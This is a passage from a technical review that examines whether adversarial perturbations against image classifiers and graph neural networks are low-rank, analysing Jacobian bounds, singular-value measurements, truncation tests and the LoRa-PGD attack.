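The formula uses the Jacobian at the current image $x + \delta_t$, so the Jacobian changes during the attack. Liu and colleagues assume that networks are piecewise affine, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the scores within each region are a linear function plus a constant. This is true of networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. It isn't strictly true of the vision transformers that Liu and colleagues also tested, which have smooth activation functions and attention layers. Even in a ReLU network, the nearest decision boundary may lie in a different region from $x$. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019)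 drops the higher-order terms only for "sufficiently small" perturbations, without giving a size.

Suppose the first step in the example switches a ReLU unit on and changes $J_k$ to $(0,2,1,0)$. The new difference is $w' = (-1,2,-1,0)$. A step of $0.1w$ followed by a step of $0.1w'$ adds up to $(-0.2, 0.4, -0.3, 0)$. Each step lies in the row space at the point where the attacker takes it, but their sum lies outside the original row space because its third entry is not twice its first.

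The bound therefore holds for each step but not for the whole path. Over $T$ steps, the row spaces together may have up to $T(C-1)$ dimensions. For a 40-step attack on ImageNet, that limit is 39,960 dimensions, more than a quarter of the input space. The true number may be far smaller if the Jacobian changes little along the path, but the derivation includes no estimate of how much it changes.

### Steps that leave the row space

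Even where the Jacobian is constant, many attacks transform the gradient into a vector outside the row space. PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget moves along the sign of the gradient. In the example, $\mathrm{sign}(w) = (-1,1,-1,0)$, which is not of the form $(a, 2b, 2a, c)$.

The sign is not an implementation detail that one could leave out. If the derivation minimises the $\ell_\infty$ norm instead of the $\ell_2$ norm, it gives

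$$\delta^*_\infty = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. Here this is $0.6 \cdot (-1,1,-1,0)$. It closes the same gap of 3 and changes no pixel by more than 0.6, whereas $\delta^*$ changes two pixels by 0.67. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of a perfectly linear classifier can thus lie outside the row space.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect on real images is large. If the entries of a gradient were independent draws from a normal distribution, the gradient and its sign would have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so about 64% of the squared length of the sign step would lie along the gradient. Nearly all of the remaining 36% would fall outside the row space, which takes up less than 1% of the dimensions on ImageNet. The entries of real gradients are not independent, so the actual share will differ.

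The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an $\ell_2$ norm but has a similar problem. Its change of variables multiplies each pixel's gradient by a separate factor. The Adam optimiser then divides each entry by a running estimate of its typical size, which makes the first update almost exactly a sign step. Liu and colleagues apply the gradient formula to this attack too, but the formula correctly describes only the gradient with respect to the image, not the step the attack takes.

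Clipping pixel values to the valid range can also move a perturbation out of the row space. If the first pixel in the example is 0, the attacker cannot reduce it by 1/3, and clipping leaves $(0, 2/3, -2/3, 0)$, which is outside the row space. The clipped perturbation also no longer fools the classifier, because it reduces the gap of 3 by only 8/3.

Random starting points add noise in all directions, and on average only a fraction $C/d$ of the noise's squared length lies in a row space of dimension $C$. While the Jacobian stays constant, raw gradient steps cannot cancel the noise outside that space, and only the projection back onto the perturbation budget can shrink it.

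An $\ell_2$ attack that starts at the original image and never reaches the pixel limits avoids all of these complications. For one image, as long as the scores stay linear, the attack's gradients all lie in a subspace of at most $C - 1$ dimensions, and so does the shortest successful perturbation. In this regime, projecting any perturbation onto the row space leaves the scores unchanged and does not make the perturbation longer.

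Successful perturbations do not have to lie in the row space, though. Adding $(0.2, 0, -0.1, 0)$ to $\delta^*$ changes none of the three scores and makes the perturbation only slightly longer. In the linear regime, the perturbations that make $k$ overtake $y$ fill half of the $d$-dimensional input space. A white-box attacker gains little from knowing the row space because one backward pass already gives a useful direction inside it. A black-box attacker would gain much more but cannot compute the Jacobian.

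### Matrix rank and the pooling of many images

For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues infer low matrix rank directly from the gradient formula. They argue that because every step is low-rank, each colour channel of a perturbation can be stored as the product of two thin matrices, as LoRA does with weight updates. But a small row space does not imply low matrix rank, as the sixteen-pixel classifier showed. On ImageNet, the bound of 1,000 dimensions is also larger than 224, the highest rank a channel can have, so it could not restrict a channel's rank even if the two quantities were comparable. Any case for low matrix rank has to come from measurements of the perturbations.

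The bound also does not determine whether perturbations of different images share a subspace. The table compares the number of classes with the number of input entries for three standard datasets, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The last column extends the earlier CIFAR-10 calculation to the other two datasets. Its values are $d/C$ rounded up, not measurements, and they assume that each row space has the full $C$ dimensions and that the row spaces do not overlap.

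| Dataset | Classes $C$ | Input entries $d$ | $C/d$ | Images that could fill the space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 784 | 1.28% | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,072 | 0.33% | 308 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 150,528 | 0.66% | 151 |

With the tighter bound of $C - 1$, the numbers of images are 88, 342 and 151. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the row spaces of the Jacobians at one image from every sixth or seventh class could together span the input space. In practice the row spaces may overlap heavily, and the fast decay of singular values in *Universal adversarial perturbations* suggests that they do, but this is an empirical finding about trained networks and does not follow from the number of classes.

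The ratio $C/d$ also depends on image resolution. Doubling the height and width of ImageNet inputs makes $d$ four times as large and reduces the ratio to 0.17%. If the model first shrinks the image back to its old size, it has as many useful directions as before, but its gradients seem to occupy a smaller part of the input space. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the same number of classes, so the difference between their ratios comes entirely from the size of the images.

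### The effective rank of input Jacobians

The bound of $C$ might still be much too high, because it doesn't depend on the sizes of the singular values. To first order, a unit step along the Jacobian's $i$-th right singular vector changes the scores by a vector of length $\sigma_i$, the corresponding singular value. If most of the $C$ singular values are tiny, an attacker has far fewer than $C$ useful directions.

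The participation ratio measures this without a cut-off. Applied to singular values, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

The ratio equals $n$ if there are $n$ equal singular values and approaches 1 if one dominates. The rows of the four-pixel example are perpendicular, so its singular values are the row lengths, $\sqrt5$, 2 and 1, and the ratio is 2.74. Shrinking the third row to length 0.01 lowers the ratio to 2.00, although the rank is still 3.

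*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) applies this ratio to image encoders, which output a vector of features instead of class scores. One of them, Barlow Twins, has a flat spectrum, so it is about equally sensitive to many input directions. Deep vision networks therefore don't always have a low effective rank, though encoders and classifiers may well differ in this respect.

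For some classifiers, the architecture alone limits the Jacobian's rank to less than the number of classes. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) defines the bottleneck rank of a function as the smallest number of intermediate values through which one can compute it. The Jacobian's rank can never exceed this number. A classifier computes its scores from the features in its last hidden layer, so the Jacobian's rank is at most the width of that layer. *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) lists the widths for several ImageNet models, which have 1,000 classes. The small vision transformer ViT-T has 192 final features and ResNet-18 has 512, so their Jacobians have rank at most 192 and 512. ResNet-50 has 2,048, so its bound is still 1,000.

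Feng and colleagues also measured how the rank changes inside networks, using the numerical rank, which counts only singular values above a small fraction of the largest one. Computing the full Jacobian for parts of ResNet-50 took over 150 GB of GPU memory and several days for a single input, so they took derivatives only with respect to a central patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 input entries. The rank fell from layer to layer in all six networks tested, partly because the rank of a product of matrices cannot exceed the rank of any factor. But these measurements concern features and a small patch, so they do not give the rank of the class-score Jacobian for a whole image.

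Two other results in the same paper suggest that classifiers use fewer than 1,000 independent directions. Feng and colleagues projected ResNet-50's final features onto the 131 directions in which they vary most across images, and the network kept 95% of its accuracy. They also found that some class scores, such as ResNet-50's "hamster" score, are close to a fixed weighted sum of a few others. If such a relation held exactly for every image near $x$, the same relation would hold between the rows of the Jacobian, and the rank would drop by one.

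However, both findings describe how features and scores vary across natural images. An adversarial perturbation may move the features in a direction where natural images hardly vary. The relation between the scores could then no longer hold, and the 131 directions would not capture the relevant change.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports that adversarial training makes the singular values of the Jacobian up to the last hidden layer much smaller than standard training does. This lowers the network's sensitivity but need not lower the Jacobian's effective rank, since halving every singular value changes neither the rank nor the participation ratio.

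### Other work on the same Jacobian

Liu and colleagues describe earlier research on low-rank structure as largely empirical and focused on natural data, without a theory of the perturbations themselves. They overlook at least two papers. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* gives sufficient conditions for a subspace of much lower dimension than the input to contain adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) connects perturbations directly to the Jacobian of the class scores.

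Paniagua and colleagues study an attack that dictates the model's top $K$ classes in order, which is harder than simple misclassification. The linear argument extends to this case. The attacker must satisfy $K-1$ inequalities to put the chosen classes in order and another $C-K$ to keep the remaining classes below them, for a total of $C-1$. Each inequality involves the difference between two rows, so the shortest solution combines at most $C-1$ such differences, whereas a simple misclassification needs only one.

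Paniagua and colleagues' method, RisingAttacK, builds the perturbation from the right singular vectors of a Jacobian adapted to the desired ranking, and solves a new approximate problem at each iteration. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images that four different models all classified correctly, with $K$ between 1 and 30. It consistently outperformed the best previous method on a measure that combines success rate and perturbation size. This is good evidence that the Jacobian provides useful directions for an attack with full access to the model, but it does not show how many of those directions the attack needs.

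Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, cite this result in a review of Jacobian-based explanations. They also point to evidence that networks are linear only locally. Their attack starts from small random noise, updates the image with Adam and clips the result to an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so it departs from the row space in several of the ways described above. Their paper appeared in July 2026, three months after the paper by Liu and colleagues, and does not cite it.

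The attack also shows how much the bound depends on the choice of output. It targets models that answer questions about an image in text, and its loss compares internal representations from many layers instead of class scores. The relevant Jacobian then has a row for every internal value that enters the loss. The number of rows may no longer be small compared with the number of pixels, in which case the argument from $C \ll d$ does not apply.

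## Singular values of PGD and Carlini-Wagner perturbations

To test their claim, Liu and colleagues attacked images with PGD and Carlini-Wagner and compared the singular values of each colour channel before and after. They used 1,000 randomly chosen images in each of five settings. Four settings are ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, EfficientNet, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. The fifth is a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird.

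Liu and colleagues plotted the relative changes in the singular values as histograms. About 70% of the changes lie near zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200, and the histogram for the adversarially trained model is narrower than those for the other ImageNet models. They conclude that perturbations act mainly in a few dominant directions and are therefore low-rank.

Savostianova and colleagues had published a similar plot in 2024, for PGD on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, they tested one standard model and several adversarially trained ones. PGD often changed only some of an image's singular values, so they inferred that its perturbations are approximately low-rank. This led them to develop LoRa-PGD, an attack that limits the perturbation's rank from the start.

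### What the plots measure

Neither paper prints a formula for the quantity it plots. Liu and colleagues call it the "average relative magnitude change of singular values across channels", and Savostianova and colleagues the "normalized relative change". The most natural reading, for a clean channel $X$ and its perturbation $\Delta$, is

$$c_i = \frac{|\sigma_i(X+\Delta) - \sigma_i(X)|}{\sigma_i(X)},$$

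where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value. Other readings are possible. "Normalized" could mean that they divided by the image's largest singular value. If the changes kept their signs, averaging over three channels would let some of them cancel and push the result towards zero.

Liu and colleagues also do not say how close to zero a change must be to count among the 70%. Their appendix lists settings for the Carlini-Wagner attack (1,000 iterations at a learning rate of 0.01) but no budget for PGD. The budget matters because halving a small perturbation roughly halves most of the changes, which narrows the histogram without changing the perturbation's rank.

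On any of these readings, the measure compares the singular values of two images and does not use the perturbation's own singular values, which determine its rank.

The table illustrates the difference using a 4-by-4 channel with 100, 50, 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The three perturbations applied to it each have an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.2.

| Perturbation | Its own singular values | Relative changes $c_1$ to $c_4$ |
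|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times the identity | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1%, 0.2%, 1%, 10% |
| 0.05 in every entry | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% |
| 0.1 along the other diagonal | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0001%, 0.0005%, 0.0025%, 0.01% |

The identity perturbation has full rank, but three of the four changes it makes to the image's singular values are at most 1%. The rank-one perturbation in the second row produces the same pattern at half the size. The third perturbation also has full rank, but it barely changes the singular values. Many near-zero changes in the singular values are therefore not evidence that a perturbation has low rank.

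Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, gives the mathematics behind this pattern. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of the image can change by more than the largest singular value of the perturbation. For a small perturbation and well-separated singular values, the change is approximately

$$\sigma_i(X+\Delta) - \sigma_i(X) \approx u_i^\top \Delta\, v_i,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the image's singular vectors. The image's large singular values can change only slightly in relative terms, while the same absolute change can be large compared with a small one. In Kumar's example, an attacked handwritten digit, the relative changes became large from about the fifth singular value onwards.

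The approximation also explains the third row of the table. The singular values change mainly with the diagonal entries of $\Delta$ in the basis of the image's singular vectors. A 224-by-224 channel has 224 diagonal entries, and the measure largely misses the other 49,952.

Random noise would also produce many near-zero changes in the singular values. Suppose the noise is independent in every pixel and has length 2.27, the median that Liu and colleagues report for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Each of the 150,528 entries then has a typical size of about 0.006, and so does $u_i^\top \Delta v_i$. A singular value of 6 would therefore change by about 0.1%, and the largest singular value of a uniformly mid-grey channel is much larger, at 112. Interpreting the 70% would require the same histogram for noise of equal length, which neither paper provides.

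Kumar used the small singular values to detect attacks. His test sums the squares of all singular values from a fixed position onwards and flags an image if the sum falls outside the range that contains 90% of clean training images. At perturbation sizes of 0.01 and above, it flagged every attacked MNIST digit and between 78% and 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, along with about 10% of clean images. The attacks evidently change the small singular values, but in clean digits these are often close to zero, so nearly any change to the blank background would trigger the test. The experiments do not include random noise as a control.

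### Birds and adversarially trained models

Liu and colleagues attribute the higher figure for CUB-200 to its narrow subject matter. They suggest that a bird classifier relies on fewer features, so an attack has fewer to manipulate. This may be true, but the relative changes also depend on the photographs. If bird pictures have larger singular values in the middle of the spectrum than ImageNet pictures, the same perturbation produces smaller relative changes. The comparison also rests on a single bird classifier.

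They attribute the adversarially trained model's narrower histogram to its training, which makes the model less sensitive in the directions that attacks exploit. Savostianova and colleagues offer better evidence for such a difference because they also measured the perturbations themselves. They found that the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) was smaller for PGD perturbations against adversarially trained models than for those against standard models.

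If two perturbations have the same $\ell_2$ norm, the one with the smaller nuclear norm is more concentrated in a few singular values. For example, with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, a perturbation with four equal singular values of 0.5 has a nuclear norm of 2, while a rank-one perturbation has a nuclear norm of 1. The squared nuclear norm divided by the squared $\ell_2$ norm is the participation ratio from the discussion of Jacobians. In their attack comparisons, Savostianova and colleagues fixed the $\ell_2$ norm at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for ImageNet. Assuming they did the same here, attacks on adversarially trained models have a lower effective rank, which agrees with Liu and colleagues.

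### The truncation test

As a more direct test, Liu and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 random images, kept only the largest 20% of each perturbation's singular values and rebuilt the perturbation from those. The median $\ell_2$ norm was 2.27 for the original perturbations and 2.44 for the rebuilt ones. They regard the closeness of these medians as further support for low rank.

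Dropping 80% of a perturbation's singular values cannot make it longer, because its squared length is the sum of its squared singular values. If no image's perturbation gets longer, the median length cannot rise either. Clipping pixel values to the valid range cannot add length, and although rounding them to 8 bits can, it would raise a length of 2.27 only to about 2.31 if the rounding errors are independent.

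The description must therefore be missing a step. Liu and colleagues may have scaled each truncated perturbation up until it fooled the model again. Or they may have taken the median over only the images where the truncated perturbation still worked, in which case the two medians describe different groups of images. They do not mention rescaling or selecting images in the main text or the appendices. They also do not name the model or report how many truncated perturbations still succeeded.

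Rescaling seems the more likely explanation, because the paper's other experiments measure attacks by the smallest distortion that causes an error. On that assumption, one can estimate how concentrated the perturbations are. Call the squared length of a perturbation its energy, and let $E$ be the share of energy in the largest fifth of the singular values. In a linear model, the shortest successful perturbation $\delta$ points along the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, so any other perturbation closes the gap between the two scores in proportion to its inner product with $\delta$. For the truncated perturbation $\delta_r$, this is

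$$\delta^\top \delta_r = \|\delta_r\|_2^2 = E\,\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The truncated perturbation closes only a share $E$ of the gap, and the attacker has to multiply it by $1/E$. Its length before scaling is $\sqrt{E}\,\|\delta\|_2$, so after scaling it is

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{E}}.$$

Setting this to 2.44 for an original length of 2.27 gives $E = (2.27/2.44)^2 \approx 0.87$, so the largest fifth of the singular values would hold about 87% of the energy.

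For a large square matrix of independent Gaussian noise, the share is about 54% according to random matrix theory. The same truncation and rescaling would lengthen a perturbation with that spectrum from 2.27 to about 3.10. Noise would need 46% of its singular values, or 103 out of 224, to reach a share of 87%. By this estimate, Carlini-Wagner perturbations are more compressible than noise and need a little under half as many components. Liu and colleagues do not make this calculation, which assumes rescaling and linear scores and treats the ratio of two medians as the ratio for a typical image. If they selected images instead of rescaling, the share cannot be derived from their numbers.

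A share of 87% may also simply reflect an attack's focus on one part of the image. Gaussian noise that fills a square of 98 by 98 pixels and is zero elsewhere has at most 98 nonzero singular values, and the 45 largest also hold about 87% of the energy. Such a square covers 19% of the image, which is a plausible size for the object being classified. Real perturbations have no such sharp border, but the example shows that location alone can produce the estimated concentration of energy.

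The storage saving is modest too. A fifth of 224 singular values is about 45, and storing a 224-by-224 channel of rank 45 takes 20,160 numbers instead of 50,176. This is 40% of the original, compared with 0.39% for the rank-8 LoRA update in the earlier example.

Savostianova and colleagues ran a truncation test that measures success. They ran ordinary PGD, reduced the finished perturbation to rank $r$ and recorded how often the model still gave its original answer. In all their tests, the truncated perturbations were essentially as effective as those of LoRa-PGD. The paper gives running times for them but no separate success rates. The running times were much longer on the standard ImageNet model because of the extra decomposition. The test is still more informative than a change in median length, because an attacker cares whether the perturbation still works.

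### The spectrum of the perturbation itself

Cho, Ko and Kang (2026), in *SRAP*, decomposed PGD perturbations directly. They wanted to protect photographs of faces from face-swapping software by adding a perturbation that hides the person's identity from it. Their PGD attack therefore targets two image encoders, one of which extracts facial identity, and works on channels of 512 by 512 pixels under an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

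The table's third column gives the average energy they measured in the largest singular values, for ten images. The last column is an estimate for a Gaussian noise matrix of the same size, calculated like the 54% above.

| Singular values kept | Share of 512 | Energy, PGD perturbation | Energy, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 58.5% | 14% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 83.2% | 31% |
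| 100 | 19.5% | 94.2% | 53% |

PGD perturbations concentrate much more of their energy in the largest singular values than noise does. The largest fifth of the singular values account for 94% of the energy, more than the estimate for the Carlini-Wagner attack. None of the perturbations is strictly low-rank, since the remaining 412 singular values still account for 6%.

Cho and colleagues compared the perturbations with noise in two ways. Shuffling a perturbation's pixels, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement, made the spectrum much flatter. They also counted the singular values above $2s\sqrt{n}$, which is close to the largest singular value of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix of independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The median perturbation had about 31 above this level and about 23 above a stricter one. The researchers warn that these counts are not a significance test, because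 a perturbation is not a low-rank signal plus independent noise.

As with the sixteen-pixel classifier, the result depends on how the pixels are arranged, and here the arrangement appears to be smooth. The 50 largest components had 31% of their energy in high spatial frequencies, compared with 93% for the remainder. Location alone is a less likely explanation here, because PGD strongly perturbed both the face and the background.

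Cho and colleagues also ran the attack from different random starting points and compared the leading singular vectors. The overlap between runs, minus the overlap expected by chance, was greatest for about the first 45 vectors. So part of the leading structure comes from the model and the image rather than the starting noise. Mądry and colleagues found nearly perpendicular perturbations, which is compatible with this result because two perturbations can have the same row and column patterns but combine them differently.

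The leading components also produce most of the perturbation's effect. When Cho and colleagues truncated the perturbation at every step of the attack, its effect on identity grew quickly with the permitted rank and levelled off near 50. Their sample of ten aligned face photographs is small and uniform, and encoders may behave differently from classifiers. But the loss depends on encoder features rather than class scores, so the number of classes cannot explain why the perturbation is concentrated in its leading components.

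### Attacks on graphs

A graph consists of nodes, such as scientific papers, and edges that link them, such as citations. Its adjacency matrix has a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, studied Nettack, an attack that alters a few edges and node features to make a graph neural network misclassify one chosen node. They plotted the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after the attack and found that it mainly changed the small ones and hardly changed the large ones. They called Nettack a high-rank attack.

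They turned this into a defence by replacing the attacked matrices with rank-10 approximations and retraining the network. On the citation network CiteSeer, the undefended network classified 83% of the target nodes correctly before the attack and 2% after it. The defended network classified 64% correctly after the attack, and its accuracy on the same nodes in clean data was only slightly lower than the undefended network's, at 80%.

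Entezari and colleagues use "high-rank" to refer to a position in the list of the clean graph's singular values, which runs from largest to smallest. The matrix of edge changes has very low rank, so the term does not imply a contrast with low-rank perturbations in images. They attacked each target node directly, so all the changed edges meet at that node and occupy only one row and one column of the matrix, which therefore has rank at most 2. For a node with seven neighbours, Nettack makes nine changes, and the resulting matrix has two nonzero singular values, both equal to 3. The connected part of CiteSeer that they used has 2,110 nodes, so the maximum possible rank is 2,110.

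Savostianova and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar plot. They write that PGD mainly affects the "lower part" of the image's spectrum and take this as a sign of low rank. If they mean the small singular values, both groups observed the same thing. A change confined to small singular values is compatible with either conclusion, since both the rank-one perturbation and the identity in the 4-by-4 example had their largest relative effect there.

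*Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) repeats the observation for Nettack and Mettack, which attacks the whole graph, and adds that both increase the rank of the adjacency matrix. For a direct Nettack attack, the increase cannot exceed 2, because the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. Mettack can change edges all over the graph, so this limit does not apply.

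Entezari and colleagues also built an attack called LowBlow, which replaces some of the leading singular values and vectors of the edge changes with those of the clean graph. They describe it as low-rank, though its changes can have a higher matrix rank than Nettack's. LowBlow reduced accuracy on CiteSeer's target nodes to 5%, and the rank-10 defence restored it only to 31%. But the attack was easier to notice because it altered the distribution of the number of edges per node. When the researchers allowed only changes that preserved this distribution, the differences were again in the small singular values.

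Where Nettack falls in the spectrum thus depends partly on the requirement that the attack stay inconspicuous and partly on what the attacker knows about the defence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) adapts Nettack to the low-rank defence by reweighting its score for each candidate edge. The adapted attack avoids differentiating through the decomposition because the singular vectors and their gradients are too sensitive to small changes in the graph.

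## LoRa-PGD, an attack with a fixed rank

The truncation tests reduced the rank of perturbations after an attack had produced them. Savostianova and colleagues also built an attack, LoRa-PGD, that fixes the rank before the search begins. It copies LoRA more literally than any other attack does, writing each colour channel of the perturbation as the product of two thin matrices and optimising those matrices instead of the pixels.

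### Optimising two factors

For a channel of $N$ by $M$ pixels and a chosen rank $r$, the attack keeps a matrix $U$ with $N$ rows and $r$ columns and a matrix $V$ with $r$ rows and $M$ columns. At each step it multiplies them, scales the product to the $\ell_2$ budget $\tau$, adds it to the image $X$ and clips the pixel values:

$$\tilde X = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(X + \tau\,\frac{UV}{\|UV\|_2}\right).$$

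It then computes the loss $L$ at $\tilde X$ and moves each factor by a step of length one:

$$U \leftarrow U + \frac{\nabla_U L}{\|\nabla_U L\|_2}, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \frac{\nabla_V L}{\|\nabla_V L\|_2}.$$

The norms are taken over all three channels of an image. After the last step, the attack scales the perturbation to length exactly $\tau$ and clips once more. Clipping can shorten the perturbation and can also raise its rank. For example, lowering every pixel by 0.1 is a rank-one change, but if one pixel is already at 0, clipping leaves it unchanged and the resulting change has rank two.

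As in LoRA, the gradient for each factor is the full-size gradient multiplied by the other factor, so LoRa-PGD has to compute everything that ordinary PGD computes. The factors usually grow during the attack while the step length stays fixed, so later steps tend to change the perturbation's direction less than early ones.

Savostianova and colleagues tried three starting points. The random start copies LoRA by filling one factor with Gaussian numbers and the other with zeros. The product is then zero and cannot be rescaled, so an implementation has to handle this case separately. If $V$ is the random factor, the first step can only use the part of the gradient that lies in $V$'s $r$ random directions. For example, if a 2-by-2 channel has a diagonal gradient with entries 3 and 1, and $r = 1$ and $V = (0.6, 0.8)$, the perturbation after one step raises the loss by $1.97\tau$ to first order.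 The best rank-one perturbation would raise it by $3\tau$, and a full gradient step by $3.16\tau$. Later steps can turn $V$ towards the stronger direction, but the attack has only ten steps.

The other two starts avoid this loss by truncating the fast gradient sign perturbation to rank $r$. The transfer start computes this perturbation once on a standard model and reuses it against the other models, while the warm-up start computes it on the model under attack.

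### Results at equal $\ell_2$ norm

The experiments used 5,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.25$ respectively. For each dataset, Savostianova and colleagues attacked one standard model and four adversarially trained ones from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. They varied the rank from 10% to 50% of the maximum, or 3 to 16 on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 112 on ImageNet. They measured robust accuracy, which they define as the share of images whose predicted class the attack does not change, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

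The table gives results with the random start for six of the ten models. Each label combines the name of the model's first author with a year.

| Model | Ordinary PGD | LoRa-PGD, 10% rank | 30% rank | 50% rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.018 | 0.080 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10, Wa23 | 0.850 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10, Ri20 | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.719 | 0.717 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
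| ImageNet, Li23 | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.689 | 0.690 |
| ImageNet, Sa20 | 0.399 | 0.455 | 0.442 | 0.438 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 model, LoRa-PGD at 10% rank fails on 400 of the 5,000 images, while ordinary PGD fails on 90. At 50% rank, LoRa-PGD roughly matches ordinary PGD, failing on 85. The other starts help somewhat. With the transfer start, LoRa-PGD needs only 30% rank to beat ordinary PGD, failing on 75 images, and at 50% rank it fails on 45.

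Ordinary PGD remains stronger on the adversarially trained models, giving lower accuracy in all 120 comparisons (eight models, five ranks and three starts). On Sa20, raising the rank from 10% to 50% lowers accuracy under LoRa-PGD by 0.017, but leaves it 0.039 higher than under ordinary PGD. Truncated PGD perturbations did about as well as LoRa-PGD, which suggests that the gap is due at least partly to the rank limit itself and not only to the search through two factors. Running LoRa-PGD at full rank would have tested this directly, but the experiments stop at 50%.

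How much should a rank limit cost? Suppose the loss is linear and consider one channel with gradient $G$. A gradient step of length $\tau$ raises the loss by $\tau\|G\|_2$. The best step of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ largest singular values of $G$ and raises the loss by

$$\tau\sqrt{E_r}\,\|G\|_2,$$

where $E_r$ is their share of the gradient's energy. If $G$ were pure Gaussian noise, half of its singular values would hold about 89% of the energy, so an attack at half rank would keep about 95% of its effect. Matching PGD at half rank is therefore poor evidence of special structure in the gradient, since an attack on a structureless gradient would nearly manage it too.

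The results at 10% rank are more informative. A noise-like gradient would have about 31% of its energy in the top 10% of its singular values, so the attack would keep 56% of its effect, as if the budget on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 0.5 to 0.28. To tell whether LoRa-PGD does better than that, we would need results for ordinary PGD at a budget of 0.28, which Savostianova and colleagues do not report.

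Even so, the experiment shows that effective low-rank perturbations exist. On the standard models, perturbations with a tenth of the possible rank fool the network on at least 92% of images within an ordinary budget. This doesn't mean that an attack without a rank limit would produce such perturbations. In the counterexample of the sixteen-pixel classifier, the shortest successful perturbation has full rank and length 0.4, but a rank-one change to a single diagonal pixel also works once the budget reaches 0.8. A low-rank attack can therefore succeed because the budget is large enough for a less efficient perturbation. Standard models probably leave more room for such perturbations than adversarially trained ones, which would explain why the rank limit weakens the attack so little on standard models.

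LoRA's experiments also fix the rank in advance, and on GPT-3 even rank 1 came within the run-to-run variation of full fine-tuning. By contrast, LoRa-PGD at rank 3 out of 32 fails on more than four times as many images as ordinary PGD does, even against the standard model.

### Nuclear-norm budgets

The paper's strongest results for low rank come from a second test, in which Savostianova and colleagues gave LoRa-PGD the same nuclear norm as the ordinary PGD perturbation instead of the same $\ell_2$ norm. They compute the nuclear norm as the sum of a channel's singular values, averaged over the three channels. With this budget, LoRa-PGD lowers accuracy more than ordinary PGD on every model at every rank. At 10% rank, it lowers accuracy on Wa23 to 0.718, compared with 0.850 for ordinary PGD, and on Sa20 to 0.237, compared with 0.399.

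This comparison favours low rank by construction. At equal nuclear norm, a rank-one perturbation has twice the $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation with four equal singular values.

More generally, a channel with $k$ equal singular values and nuclear norm $\nu$ has an $\ell_2$ norm of $\nu/\sqrt{k}$. If a full-rank perturbation has $R$ equal singular values and a low-rank one has $r$, then at the same nuclear norm the low-rank one is longer by a factor of

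$$\sqrt{R/r}.$$

The factor is about 3.2 at 10% rank and 1.4 at 50% if the singular values are equal. In real perturbations they are unequal, which lowers the factor when the full-rank spectrum is uneven and raises it when the low-rank spectrum is uneven. The exact factor is the square root of the full-rank perturbation's participation ratio divided by the low-rank perturbation's. Savostianova and colleagues do not report the $\ell_2$ norms of their perturbations in this test, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

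They attribute the improvement to low-rank attacks concentrating on more sensitive parts of the singular spectrum. A simpler explanation is that these attacks have a larger $\ell_2$ norm at equal nuclear norm. This also explains why the effect of rank reverses between the two tests. On Wa23, raising the rank from 10% to 50% makes the attack stronger at equal $\ell_2$ norm but weaker at equal nuclear norm, where accuracy rises from 0.718 to 0.822. If low-rank perturbations hit more sensitive directions, they should also have an advantage at equal $\ell_2$ norm, but they have none on the adversarially trained models.

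A nuclear-norm budget can still be useful for testing defences. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020) had proposed one four years earlier in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, mainly to test defences against changes that the usual norms do not describe. One defence they attacked deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image by matrix completion, which assumes the true image is close to low-rank. Ordinary perturbations need not share that structure, so rebuilding may remove them, but a low-rank perturbation might remain.

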